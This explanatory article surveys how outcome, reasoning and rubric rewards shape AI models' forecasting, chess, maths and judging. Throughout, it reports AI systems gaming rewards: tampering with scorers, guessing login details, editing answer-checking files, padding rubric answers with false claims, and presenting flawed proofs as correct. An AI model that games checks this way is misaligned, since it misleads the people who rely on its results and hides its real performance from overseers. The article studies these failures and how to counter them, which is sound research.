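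The researchers chose vulnerable environments on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often normal training produces this result. They consider it a plausible picture of a training run without the company's usual efforts to prevent cheating. Those efforts don't catch every problem at first. While training Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that some environments were accidentally rewarding the model for guessing login details, and that the habit had spread to other environments. It removed the affected environments from later runs. Overall, the model's rate of successful cheating in training was at or near the lowest of any recent Anthropic model.

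Researchers can measure cheating by setting tasks that no honest attempt can pass. NIST, the US standards agency, describes "impossible" versions of common benchmarks on which some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. But cheating rates vary widely among newer models. In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan tested models for scorer tampering and other shortcuts. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of scenarios and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. The seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models, so highly capable models don't have to cheat often.

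## Forecasting models trained on what happened

Real events give developers a check that is hard for a model to manipulate, since a forecast of rain can't make it rain. A weak set of tests is less reliable because a faulty program can pass it. Real events also provide a way to score answers to questions where readers' ratings are a poor guide, as in the forecasting tournament. The main drawback is luck, because a bad forecast often scores better than a good one on a single question.

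### From a resolved question to a reward

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet real money on future events. Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, which sells this kind of training. Waiting for each event would have made training far too slow, so the researchers used past events and hid the results from the model.

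They collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. For each one, they picked a random date between the question's opening and its scheduled close, and gathered news headlines from before that date. The model read the question and the headlines, wrote out its reasoning and ended with a probability. A program extracted the probability and calculated the reward:

Reward = −(p − y)²

Here p is the forecast, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The reward is the Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale with a minus sign in front, so a lower Brier score earns a higher reward.

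Suppose the model makes four forecasts for the same question, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. The rewards are −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04. Subtracting their average of −0.30 gives −0.34, −0.06, +0.14 and +0.26, so training makes responses like the last two more likely. It reinforces all the reasoning in those responses, including any that had nothing to do with why the event happened.

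Some responses contained no usable probability. In training, these scored −1, the same as a forecast of 100% for something that didn't happen, so a model could never score higher by leaving out the number. In the final tests, the researchers gave such responses a Brier score of only 0.25, the same as a 50% forecast.

The model saw each question once, in chronological order, because repeating them led it to learn the outcomes themselves. All 1,265 test questions had forecast dates after the last training question resolved. The researchers also removed test questions where the headlines seemed to give away the result.

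The table shows the results, and lower is better in both columns. To measure calibration error, the researchers sorted the forecasts into ten groups, compared each group's average forecast with the share of its events that happened, and averaged the gaps.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
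| Trained model, a different training method | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |

Training closed about two-fifths of the accuracy gap between the original model and the market price. Both trained versions had also learned from about 100,000 questions that Lightning Rod Labs' software generated. The combined forecasts were reliably more accurate than those of o1, a much larger model, but combining forecasts often improves accuracy by itself. The other trained version's lead over o1 could be due to chance.

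The researchers also simulated betting one share on every question. Bets based on the combined forecasts would have cost $433 and made a profit of $52, compared with a profit of $39 for o1. Almost all of the $52 came from questions where the market price was between 40% and 60%. The simulation assumes a bettor could always buy at one cent above the last quoted price, which may not be possible in a market with few traders.

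Developers can also have language models write the questions and look up the outcomes. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) drew its training questions from old news articles and used a separate model to read later news and decide what had happened. That model never saw the forecasts, so its mistakes could add noise but couldn't favour forecasts that sounded good. After training on 5,120 such questions, a 32-billion-parameter model improved its Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting website Metaculus. A related model seven times as large scored 0.211. The smaller model's starting score was about what a forecaster would get by always saying 50%, so it had a lot of room to improve. All four authors work for Lightning Rod Labs.

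Even when forecasts are scored against real outcomes, automatically written questions can give away their own answers. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated questions from about 248,000 news articles and found that over 40% of those they selected contained the answer, despite instructions not to include it. Training on the unrepaired questions made a model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

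### Why a single outcome is weak evidence

Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%. Forecaster A says 70% and forecaster B says 90%. On the 0-to-1 scale, they score as follows.

| | Event happens (70% of the time) | Event does not happen (30%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| B says 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

A is the better forecaster, but B gets the better score 70% of the time. B wins by 0.08 but loses by 0.32, so A gets the better average score only over many questions.

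On average, A leads by 0.04 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.18. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average lead is 0.18 divided by the square root of n. The expected lead reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance, after about 84 questions. If B had said 75%, a much smaller mistake, it would take about 1,340. Real questions often depend on each other, and ten questions about one election provide much less information than ten unrelated ones.

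Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, list this noise and the rarity of similar events to learn from among the main obstacles to training forecasters. They add that a model can earn a good reward on these questions without learning to reason properly. Chandak and colleagues make the same criticism of yes-or-no questions, where a model that reasons badly still has about an even chance of being right. They therefore asked open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister, which a model is much less likely to get right by luck.

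### How forecasts drift to 0% and 100%

Reinforcement learning can average out noise over thousands of questions, but only if it keeps the sizes of the wins and losses. Training commonly subtracts the average from a question's rewards and then divides by their standard deviation, but this division removes that information.

Suppose a model makes only two forecasts, 70% and 90%, for an event whose true probability is 70%. The 90% forecast has the better Brier score by 0.08 if the event happens, and the worse one by 0.32 if it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference in size, so the better forecast gets +1 and the worse one gets −1 in both cases. The 90% forecast scores better 70% of the time, so training favours it even though its expected Brier score is worse.

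Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, worked out the general effect. Dividing by the standard deviation makes training aim for a probability that can differ from the true one. For a yes-or-no question with a true chance of q, and many forecasts clustered closely around p, their formula reduces to:

Target = qp / (qp + (1 − q)(1 − p))

If q and p are both 70%, the forecasts are already right, but the target is 84%. Once the forecasts reach 84%, the target rises to 93%, and then to 97%. A proper scoring rule therefore doesn't guarantee honest forecasts if the training method rescales the scores.

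Turtel and colleagues saw this drift in their 2025 experiment. When they divided by the standard deviation, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model wrote that the chance was "extremely low, almost zero" and answered 0. In another response it wrote, "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1."

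Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were in those ranges, but some responses switched between English and Chinese or broke off into fragments. The researchers then added penalties for gibberish, text in the wrong language and missing explanations. In the larger training run with these penalties, 13.1% of forecasts were in the extreme ranges, and gibberish was less common but still occurred.

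Ye and colleagues tested the division by training the same model with and without it. Dividing made the forecasts steadily worse, mostly by making them too extreme, but the model picked the right outcome about as often as it did without the division. A developer who tracked only the share of correct picks would have missed the problem.

### Choosing what to score

Small changes to the reward can also change which answers a model gives. Chandak and colleagues asked a model for a short answer and a probability q that the answer was right. Their version of the Brier score, in which higher is better, gave 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

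On a hard question, the model's best guess might have a 10% chance of being right. If it reports 10%, it scores 0.01 on average. Answering "Unknown" with a probability of zero scores 0, which is almost as good. The trained model answered "Unknown" with a probability near zero about 40% of the time, so it rarely tried the unlikely answers that it needed to learn from.

The researchers then added 1 to the reward for every right answer. The 10% guess now earned 0.11 on average, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. The bonus depended only on whether the answer was right, so it didn't encourage exaggerated probabilities. With the combined reward, the model got more answers right and its probabilities scored about as well as before. Rewarding only right answers made the probabilities score worse than if the model had put 0% on everything.

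*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether it matters which proper scoring rule developers use. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions under five rules, all of which give an honest forecast the best expected score. Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software produced the data. Another author, Philip Tetlock, worked on the forecasting tournament.

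The rules differ in which mistakes they penalise most. Suppose one forecaster gives 90% and another gives 99% to something that doesn't happen. The Brier score penalises them by 0.81 and 0.98. The *log score*, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, penalises them by 2.3 and 4.6, so the second forecaster's penalty is twice the first's. Of the two "beta" rules, one puts more weight on mistakes at low probabilities and the other on mistakes near 50%.

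| Rule used in training | Brier score | Calibration error | Average response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Beta, weighted to low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta, weighted to the middle | 0.173 | 0.095 | 2,692 |
| No training | 0.186 | 0.110 | 663 |

The first four rules produced almost equally accurate forecasters, and the researchers mainly ran each rule once, so their ranking means little. But the forecasters made different kinds of mistakes. By the researchers' estimates, the model trained on the Brier score made the most use of relevant information, while the one trained on the log score had the least random variation. This difference remained when the researchers repeated both runs with three random starting points.

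This could affect which rule a developer should choose. Averaging several forecasts removes much of their random variation, so noise matters less to someone who can average than to someone who will act on a single forecast. The study covered one model and one set of news questions, and the researchers don't claim any rule is best in general.

### What happens to the reasoning

None of the five rules rewarded or penalised length, but the longest responses, which came from the least accurate of the trained models, were more than seven times as long as the shortest. Outcome rewards can therefore greatly change how much reasoning a model writes, and the extra reasoning need not improve its forecasts.

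*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained to read descriptions of two research ideas and predict which had scored better on a given benchmark. A right prediction earned +3 and a wrong one −3, with small bonuses for including the markers around the reasoning and the answer. Partway through training, the model stopped writing any reasoning but still collected the bonus for the reasoning markers.

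The researchers added a penalty for responses under 600 characters and adjusted another setting. The model then repeated three or four sentences before giving its prediction.

Training the model to imitate written reasoning before reinforcement learning prevented this. One set of examples came from explanations in published papers and covered only 170 pairs of ideas. Another set came from GPT-5. With either set, the model kept writing coherent reasoning under the same reinforcement learning method, DAPO. Under another method, Dr. GRPO, the reasoning still shrank, and the model often gave superficial reasons. For example, it would prefer an idea for being "more recent" when neither description included a date.

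The table compares four versions on the researchers' own test and on 1,750 pairs of ideas that another team assembled. A prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the right idea with the pair shown in both orders, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Training | Reasoning afterwards | Researchers' test | Other team's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating correct labels only | None | 77.1% | 63.4% |
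| DAPO alone | Stopped, or repeated itself | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Imitating reasoning from papers, then DAPO | Coherent | 71.4% | 61.8% |
| Imitating reasoning from papers, then Dr. GRPO | Short and superficial | 71.4% | 67.5% |

The version with coherent reasoning was no better than the others on the first test and was the worst of the four on the second. A reader who preferred it for its explanations would have got slightly worse predictions. The researchers described the reasoning from their own reading of the outputs, and coherent reasoning may not be what produced the prediction. DAPO and Dr. GRPO differ in several ways, so it's unclear which difference made the reasoning shrink.

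Outcome training can also improve how a model finds evidence. Ye and colleagues trained a model to search for news itself and forecast the same events on several dates. Its Brier score, on a 0-to-2 scale, improved from 0.731 to 0.626, compared with 0.668 for a version trained on only one date per event. Training on several dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks before an event.

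To see where the improvement came from, the researchers saved the articles the model found before and after training and gave both sets to several models. Each forecast slightly better with the articles found after training, by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one was better by about 0.06, so most of the gain came from turning evidence into probabilities. But the trained model was also better by 0.035 with no articles, so part of what it learned was a better starting guess, not more careful reading of the evidence.

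*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme for safety researchers, compares Brier-score training with training for breadth of reasoning. To train for breadth, the researchers listed the considerations in a human-written answer and rewarded the model for the share it mentioned. If a person's answer about rent control raised three points and the model covered two, the reward would be 0.67. The researchers did not penalise the model for raising other points or reaching a different conclusion. This reward is closer to human judgement than a Brier score is, because it depends on what people thought worth mentioning.

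Training for breadth produced large improvements on other subjects and other measures of truth-seeking, mainly because the model could make use of much longer reasoning. It got better at thinking of considerations, but its judgement didn't obviously improve. It also began laying out its answers like forecasting reports, with probabilities, although the reward didn't require them.

Training on the Brier score improved forecasts more than training the model to imitate examples did. The model became better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Training for breadth helped the model find considerations and training on the Brier score helped it weigh them, so the researchers expected the two to work well together. But training for breadth first and on the Brier score second produced poor results. The researchers describe the study as a starting point rather than conclusive,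 so the poor results may be due more to that particular combination than to combining such rewards in general.

### AI forecasters and human experts in 2026

The training experiments tested models on events that had already happened. According to *ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*, such tests are error-prone, and many researchers who used them to claim that AI had beaten top forecasters admit that information about the outcomes leaked into the tests. Live tournaments are more reliable because nobody knows the answers yet.

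From January to April 2026, Metaculus compared the combined forecasts of the ten best AI systems, or bots, with those of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. On its scale, zero means equal accuracy and negative scores mean the professionals were more accurate. The bots scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals narrowly won, but the difference could easily be chance. In the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03.

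Nine of the ten professionals individually earned more points than any single bot. Metaculus ranked people and bots by total points, which put any bot that skipped questions at a disadvantage. It considers the team comparison more rigorous.

The other main comparison is ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test of AI systems against *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters still had a modest lead. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

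Half of the benchmark's questions come from data series such as share prices, where computers have an obvious advantage. The rest come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on these market questions, which the institute considers a better test of judgement about unusual events. The institute cautioned that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

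Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputes the comparison. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but some of its objections are strong. The human forecasts came from a single round in July 2024, when people worked largely alone and made few updates. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts, and both practices tend to improve accuracy. Good Judgment also objects that some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are really data questions. *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, also from Good Judgment, adds that Metaculus's professionals are not superforecasters, so their results can't settle the comparison either.

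Another objection is that AI systems may be copying the market. ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. But the superforecasters saw prices too. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) quotes one who wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right".

Dominus calculated that a forecaster who copied the market price shown would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index for market questions, where higher is better. In August 2026, Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, but about three-quarters of the leaderboard entries did no better than copying the price. The benchmark's own test models scored about 68 when given the price and 52 without it.

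In a stricter analysis of 527 entries, Dominus found that 442 did significantly worse than the market and that none demonstrably beat it after allowing for the number of tests. The benchmark scores forecasts against a price from ten days later, which is more accurate than the price shown in the question, although Dominus describes the entries as losing to the price they were shown. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market.

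The index is also misleading over time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (April 2026) reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. Their score then fell 4.7 points even though their forecasts had not changed, because the benchmark's scale depends on the difficulty of all its questions and the newer ones were harder.

These results show how accurate AI forecasting systems have become, but not how much of that accuracy comes from training on outcomes. Cassi's system breaks a question into parts, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. The bot that won the Metaculus tournament also relied on search and commercial models. Torchcast, whose systems led ForecastBench's early results on data questions in July, uses both commercial models and ones it trained.

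The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment wants a live competition where people and AI systems can update their forecasts on questions chosen by the people who have to act on the answers.

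## Rewarding the answer and the reasoning together

Forecasters held accountable for both their accuracy and their reasoning were individually as accurate as those held accountable for accuracy alone, and readers rated their rationales more highly. Developers have tried similar combinations on language models. In some subjects a program can check the reasoning, so the reward for good reasoning doesn't have to depend on readers' opinions. Chess suits this well because chess engines play far better than people and can evaluate most claims about a position numerically.

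### Teaching a model to make checkable claims

In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kyuyoung Kim and colleagues trained models to read a chess position, write an analysis and pick a move. A program can't easily check free-form analysis, so the researchers first had the models imitate 10,000 analyses in a fixed format that lets a simple program find every claim. They built these analyses from positions that Stockfish, a leading chess engine, had already evaluated. Each analysis lists three candidate moves. For each move, it gives any capture, check or forced mate, a prediction of how the game would continue, and estimates of the player's lead (in pawns) and chance of winning. It ends with the chosen move.

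The researchers then trained the models by reinforcement learning on positions from 50,000 puzzles. A program scored each claim from 0 to 1 against the engine's evaluation. A claim about a check is either right or wrong. A claimed win rate gets full marks if it is within 0.1 percentage points of the engine's figure, and the score falls steadily to zero at a gap of 10 points. If the engine puts the chance of winning at 87% and the model writes 84%, the claim scores about 0.71. A missing claim scores zero. A consistency score also depends on whether the model chose the move it had given the highest win rate.

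The combined reward is a sum:

Reward = format score + move score + weighted average of the claim scores

The move score is another chess program's estimate of the chance of winning after the model's move. The seven kinds of claim each start with a weight of about 14%, and the weights then shift towards the kinds the model gets wrong most often. Recognising checks was easy, so its weight soon fell to 5%, while the weight on predicting the continuation, the hardest part, rose to 24%.

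### The same accuracy with better analysis

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The win-rate error is the average gap between the model's win-rate estimate and the engine's, on a scale where 1 means 100 percentage points. Consistency is the share of positions where the model chose the move it rated highest in its own analysis.

| Training | Found the best move | Win-rate error | Consistency |
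|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the analyses | 0.212 | 0.310 | 0.961 |
| Then rewards for the move only | 0.534 | 0.452 | 0.721 |
| Then rewards for the move and the claims | 0.536 | 0.218 | 0.978 |

Positions had 27 legal moves on average, so finding the best one more than half the time is a good result. Answer-only training reached that accuracy but made the analysis worse. In more than a quarter of positions, the model's choice didn't follow from its own win rates. The combined reward kept the accuracy and made the analysis better than it had been before reinforcement learning.

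The error figures partly reflect how often a model left out win rates, because the researchers counted each omission as an error of 100 points, or 1.0. The model trained only on its moves often omitted win rates or gave nearly the same one for every move. For a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the error reached 1.0 and consistency fell to zero, so it had almost certainly stopped giving win rates at all. Giving no explanation is less misleading than giving a wrong one, but neither helps someone who wants to know why the model chose a move.

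A model should also be expected to get better at the claims it is rewarded for, so the researchers tested whether its choice of move depended on those claims. They reordered the moves by changing the win rates in the analyses, then checked whether the final choice changed. It did in 93.6% of positions for the model trained with the combined reward, compared with 41.5% for the model trained only on its moves, so the first model was relying much more on what it wrote. The consistency score probably explains a lot of this difference, since it directly rewards choosing the move with the highest stated win rate.

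The researchers repeated the experiment on GSM8K, the grade-school maths problems, with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters. Here the program checked the arithmetic in each step and whether the final answer matched the conclusion of the reasoning.

| Training | Right answers | Correct arithmetic claims | Answer matches reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked solutions | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
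| Then rewards for the answer only | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| Then rewards for the answer and the steps | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

Answer-only training slightly improved this model's arithmetic, although the paper's abstract reports a decline. Arithmetic got worse only in a related model that hadn't previously learned to reason in writing. Both models lost consistency.

### A language model as the judge instead

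The researchers also trained a copy of Qwen3-8B by rewarding both its moves and its analysis, which GPT-4o-mini rated for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. This is the study's closest test of a judged signal against a scored one. Two other language models then rated the analyses on the same four qualities, from 1 to 5.

| Reward for the analysis | Average rating from GPT-4o | Average rating from Gemini 3 Flash |
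|---|---|---|
| None | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini's ratings | 2.25 | 2.65 |
| Engine-checked claims | 3.42 | 3.50 |

When a model was rewarded for analysis that one judge liked, other judges liked its analysis less than unrewarded analysis. This model also drifted into informal thinking out loud. The judge's ratings added about 25% to the training time. Checking claims added only about 3%, because the researchers had already run the engine on every position.

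GPT-4o-mini is a cheap, fairly weak judge, and a better one might have done less damage. The researchers don't report how often the judge-trained model found the best move, or whether it first learned the fixed format. If it didn't, that could explain some of the other model's higher ratings, because the rating instructions favoured named moves and specific figures. The result is good evidence for using an exact check where one exists, but weaker evidence against model judges in general.

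### Rewarding judges for their reasons

Judges can also learn from a combined reward. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two responses, list reasons and pick the better one. They started with a set of human preferences with written explanations and had GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points.

In one example, two responses offer short advertisements for a product called Tips. People preferred the second because the first left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the 100-character limit, although the second omitted an idea the user had asked for. OpenAI's o3-mini also preferred the second, but for its layout and emoji. Its reasons matched none of the four human points, while those of the larger o3 matched three.

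The training reward multiplies two scores:

Reward = reasons score × verdict score

The verdict score is 1 if the model prefers the same response as people did and 0 otherwise. The reasons score is higher when the model finds more of the human points and lists them early. Suppose people gave four points, and the model's first and third reasons match two of them. The share of reasons that match so far is 1 at the first reason and 0.67 at the third. Adding these shares and dividing by the four human points gives 0.42. If the first and second reasons had matched instead, the score would be 0.50. If the verdict is wrong, the reward is zero in either case.

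When the researchers rewarded only verdicts, the share of points made by humans that the model also found fell from 25% to 21%, but with the combined reward it rose to 37%. Reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% of all reasons under verdict-only training, and almost disappeared under the combined reward. The combined reward also improved verdicts. The larger of Wang and colleagues' two models averaged 84.6% on two tests of judging, compared with 80.3% when they rewarded only its verdicts. In chess, by contrast, better reasoning had left accuracy about the same.

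The researchers also tried rewarding only the reasons. The model then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons, because the reward didn't depend on the verdict. The researchers don't say how often this happened.

Verdict-only rewards had the opposite effect on most of Fan and colleagues' maths judges, which got better at finding wrong steps. The results may differ because a judge of everyday responses can often guess which response people prefer from length or formatting, without looking for mistakes. The verdict score here is also based on human preference, so both parts of the reward come from people's opinions. This training teaches a judge to agree with people for the reasons they give, even if some of those reasons are bad.

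### Adding or multiplying

The chess reward adds its parts, while the reward for judges multiplies them. The table compares these methods on four made-up responses to one question, with a right answer scored as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The last column shows a compromise in which wrong answers earn nothing and right ones earn at least 0.6, similar to the rule *H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) used for maths problems.

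| Response | Reasoning score | Average of answer and reasoning | Product | If right, 0.6 + 0.4 × reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, strong reasoning | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Right, weak reasoning | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Wrong, convincing reasoning | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, weak reasoning | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging the answer and reasoning scores gives a convincing wrong answer 0.45. If all the model's responses to a hard question are wrong, the convincing one still scores highest, and training reinforces it. The problem gets worse as the weight on reasoning grows. With 70% of the weight on reasoning, the convincing wrong answer gets 0.63 and the right answer with weak reasoning gets only 0.44.

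Multiplying avoids this but relies heavily on the reasoning score. The four products average 0.275, so the right answer with weak reasoning scores below average and training discourages it. A developer wants this if the steps are unsound, but not if the judge merely disliked the style. Under the compromise, the same response stays well above the average of 0.41. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) proposes a different compromise, which limits the proportion by which each type of flawed step can cut the reasoning score, because otherwise a single zero could reduce the whole reward to zero.

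Tu and colleagues used a language model to score reasoning from 1 to 5 and compared their rule with simply adding the rewards. Their model solved 21 of 46 test problems with the rule and 18 with adding, a gap that could easily be chance. With adding, 34% of wrong responses scored 3 or more for their reasoning, so the judge was often rewarding convincing mistakes. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run that added rewards together, in which the total reward was still rising at step 1,302 while accuracy fell. Its remedy is to give the other rewards only when the answer is right, since changing the weights just moves the problem elsewhere.

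Multiplying can also protect against a faulty answer check. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a model on arithmetic puzzles where it could cheat by editing the file that tested its answer. A second model learned to tell its submissions from example solutions and gave higher scores to those that looked like the examples. When the researchers added this score to the test result, cheating still earned the reward for passing, but when they multiplied the two, obvious cheating earned almost nothing. With multiplication, the model cheated about 1% of the time, compared with over 96% when the researchers rewarded only the test result, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. On a bug-fixing task, adding and multiplying gave similar results. The second model saw only the submitted files, so this experiment didn't reward the written reasoning.

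Adding the rewards for the answer and the reasoning is safer when exact checks supply both, as in chess, because a wrong answer can't get much reward just by sounding good. Palandye and colleagues trained their half-billion-parameter model on rewards for steps alone, answers alone, and three weighted mixtures of the two.

| Weight on steps | Right answers | Logically well-formed solutions (of 45) |
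|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63.7% | 10 |
| 90% | 61.1% | 27 |
| 50% | 57.4% | not reported |
| 10% | 49.3% | not reported |
| 0% | 53.8% | 18 |

Giving the final answer a 10% weight lowered accuracy by 2.6 points but raised the number of well-formed solutions from 10 to 27. The untrained model already produced about 25, so the mixed reward mostly prevented the damage that step rewards did alone. Giving the steps a 10% weight led to lower accuracy than giving them none. The researchers suggest that the two signals conflicted, but they trained each version only once, so the result may be due to chance.

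### Rubrics for subjects without an engine

Most subjects have nothing like Stockfish. No program can check whether a claim about the effects of a rent cap is accurate to within a few percentage points, or whether a story's ending works. Developers who want to reward responses on these subjects increasingly use *rubrics*, lists of criteria for a good response. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early description of the method, sorts criteria into essential, important and optional ones, plus pitfalls to avoid.

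A language model decides which of a rubric's criteria a response meets, and the reward is the points earned divided by the points available. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for explaining why and 1 for mentioning what to tell the doctor. A response that meets the first and last criteria earns 6 of the 9 points, so its reward is 0.67. The reward still depends on the model's judgment, but each criterion is a much narrower question than whether the whole response is good.

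In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with different graders, then had three stronger models check the grading. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, all three checkers rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. A common mistake was crediting a two-part criterion when the response met only one part.

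Better grading solved only part of the problem. When the three strong models judged by the rubric, they preferred the responses of the medical model trained with the better grader to the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions. When they judged without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

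Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics were partly to blame. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. It is easier to list what a good answer contains than to list every way an answer could go wrong. With these weights, a model can score higher by writing more, and as responses grew longer, they contained more false claims. The researchers did not test whether changing the weights would fix this.

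Other researchers change the rubric during training so that the model has less time to exploit it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) found that with a fixed rubric for short stories, the reward kept rising but the stories stopped improving after a few hundred steps. The researchers instead started with one criterion and added another every 100 steps, and the newest criterion always carried half of the total weight. A frozen copy of the original model compared pairs of stories on each criterion. The stories kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, and people preferred them to the original model's 70.5% of the time. In a separate test, GPT-5.2 chose them over the original model's 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for stories from training with a fixed rubric.

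Human approval is stronger evidence here than it was in the experiments on convincing wrong answers, because pleasing readers is much of a story's purpose. Medical advice is different, since a patient can like an answer that is wrong. Motwani and colleagues also improved their model's score on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, by 14.6%. However, HealthBench also uses rubrics, so it could miss some of the problems that appeared when judges put the rubric aside.

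*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training starts. It also describes a method that drops a random subset of criteria at every step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. To detect gaming, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from a different model family grade the same responses, and counts the criteria that only the training judge accepted.

Developers can also combine rubrics with answer checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study in which combining checkable rewards for problems with definite answers with rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) applies rubrics to maths, where they can lower the score of a solution that jumps to a right answer the model seems to have remembered. But a strong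 language model has to write those rubrics, and people have to filter them, so the method is hard to extend to problems that current models can't solve.

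## Proofs, where the reasoning is the answer

Most maths problems used in training end in a number that a program can compare with an answer key, but proofs do not. Suppose a model must prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. The question already contains the conclusion, so every attempt can end with it. One model might write the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1 and add them to get 2(a + b + 1). Another might try 3 + 5 and 7 + 9 and declare that the pattern always holds. Only the first is a proof, but a program that compares conclusions with an answer key would score both the same.

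The reward therefore has to depend on the argument itself. A person, or a model standing in for one, can judge the argument. Alternatively, the model being trained can write the proof in a formal language so that a program can check every step.

### Strong answers and weak proofs

By early 2025, leading models matched top human competitors on the AIME, where only the final number counts. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave eleven models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for full proofs. Each model tried every problem four times, and two experts marked each attempt out of seven. The best model earned about 30% of the points, and seven of the eleven earned less than 5%.

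People who fail an olympiad problem usually know it, but these models almost always presented their solutions as correct. The researchers linked some of the faults to training on final answers. Developers often tell models to put the answer in a box so that a program can find it, and many of the models boxed an answer where the problem didn't call for one. A model called QwQ correctly worked out that every even number met the condition in one problem, then boxed only the number 2. Answer-only training is a plausible cause of this, but the study didn't compare models trained in different ways.

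Newer models have surpassed these results. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the same research group, reported that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 olympiad. In First Proof (2026), a test graded by experts, the best system had solved nine of ten research problems by October 2026.

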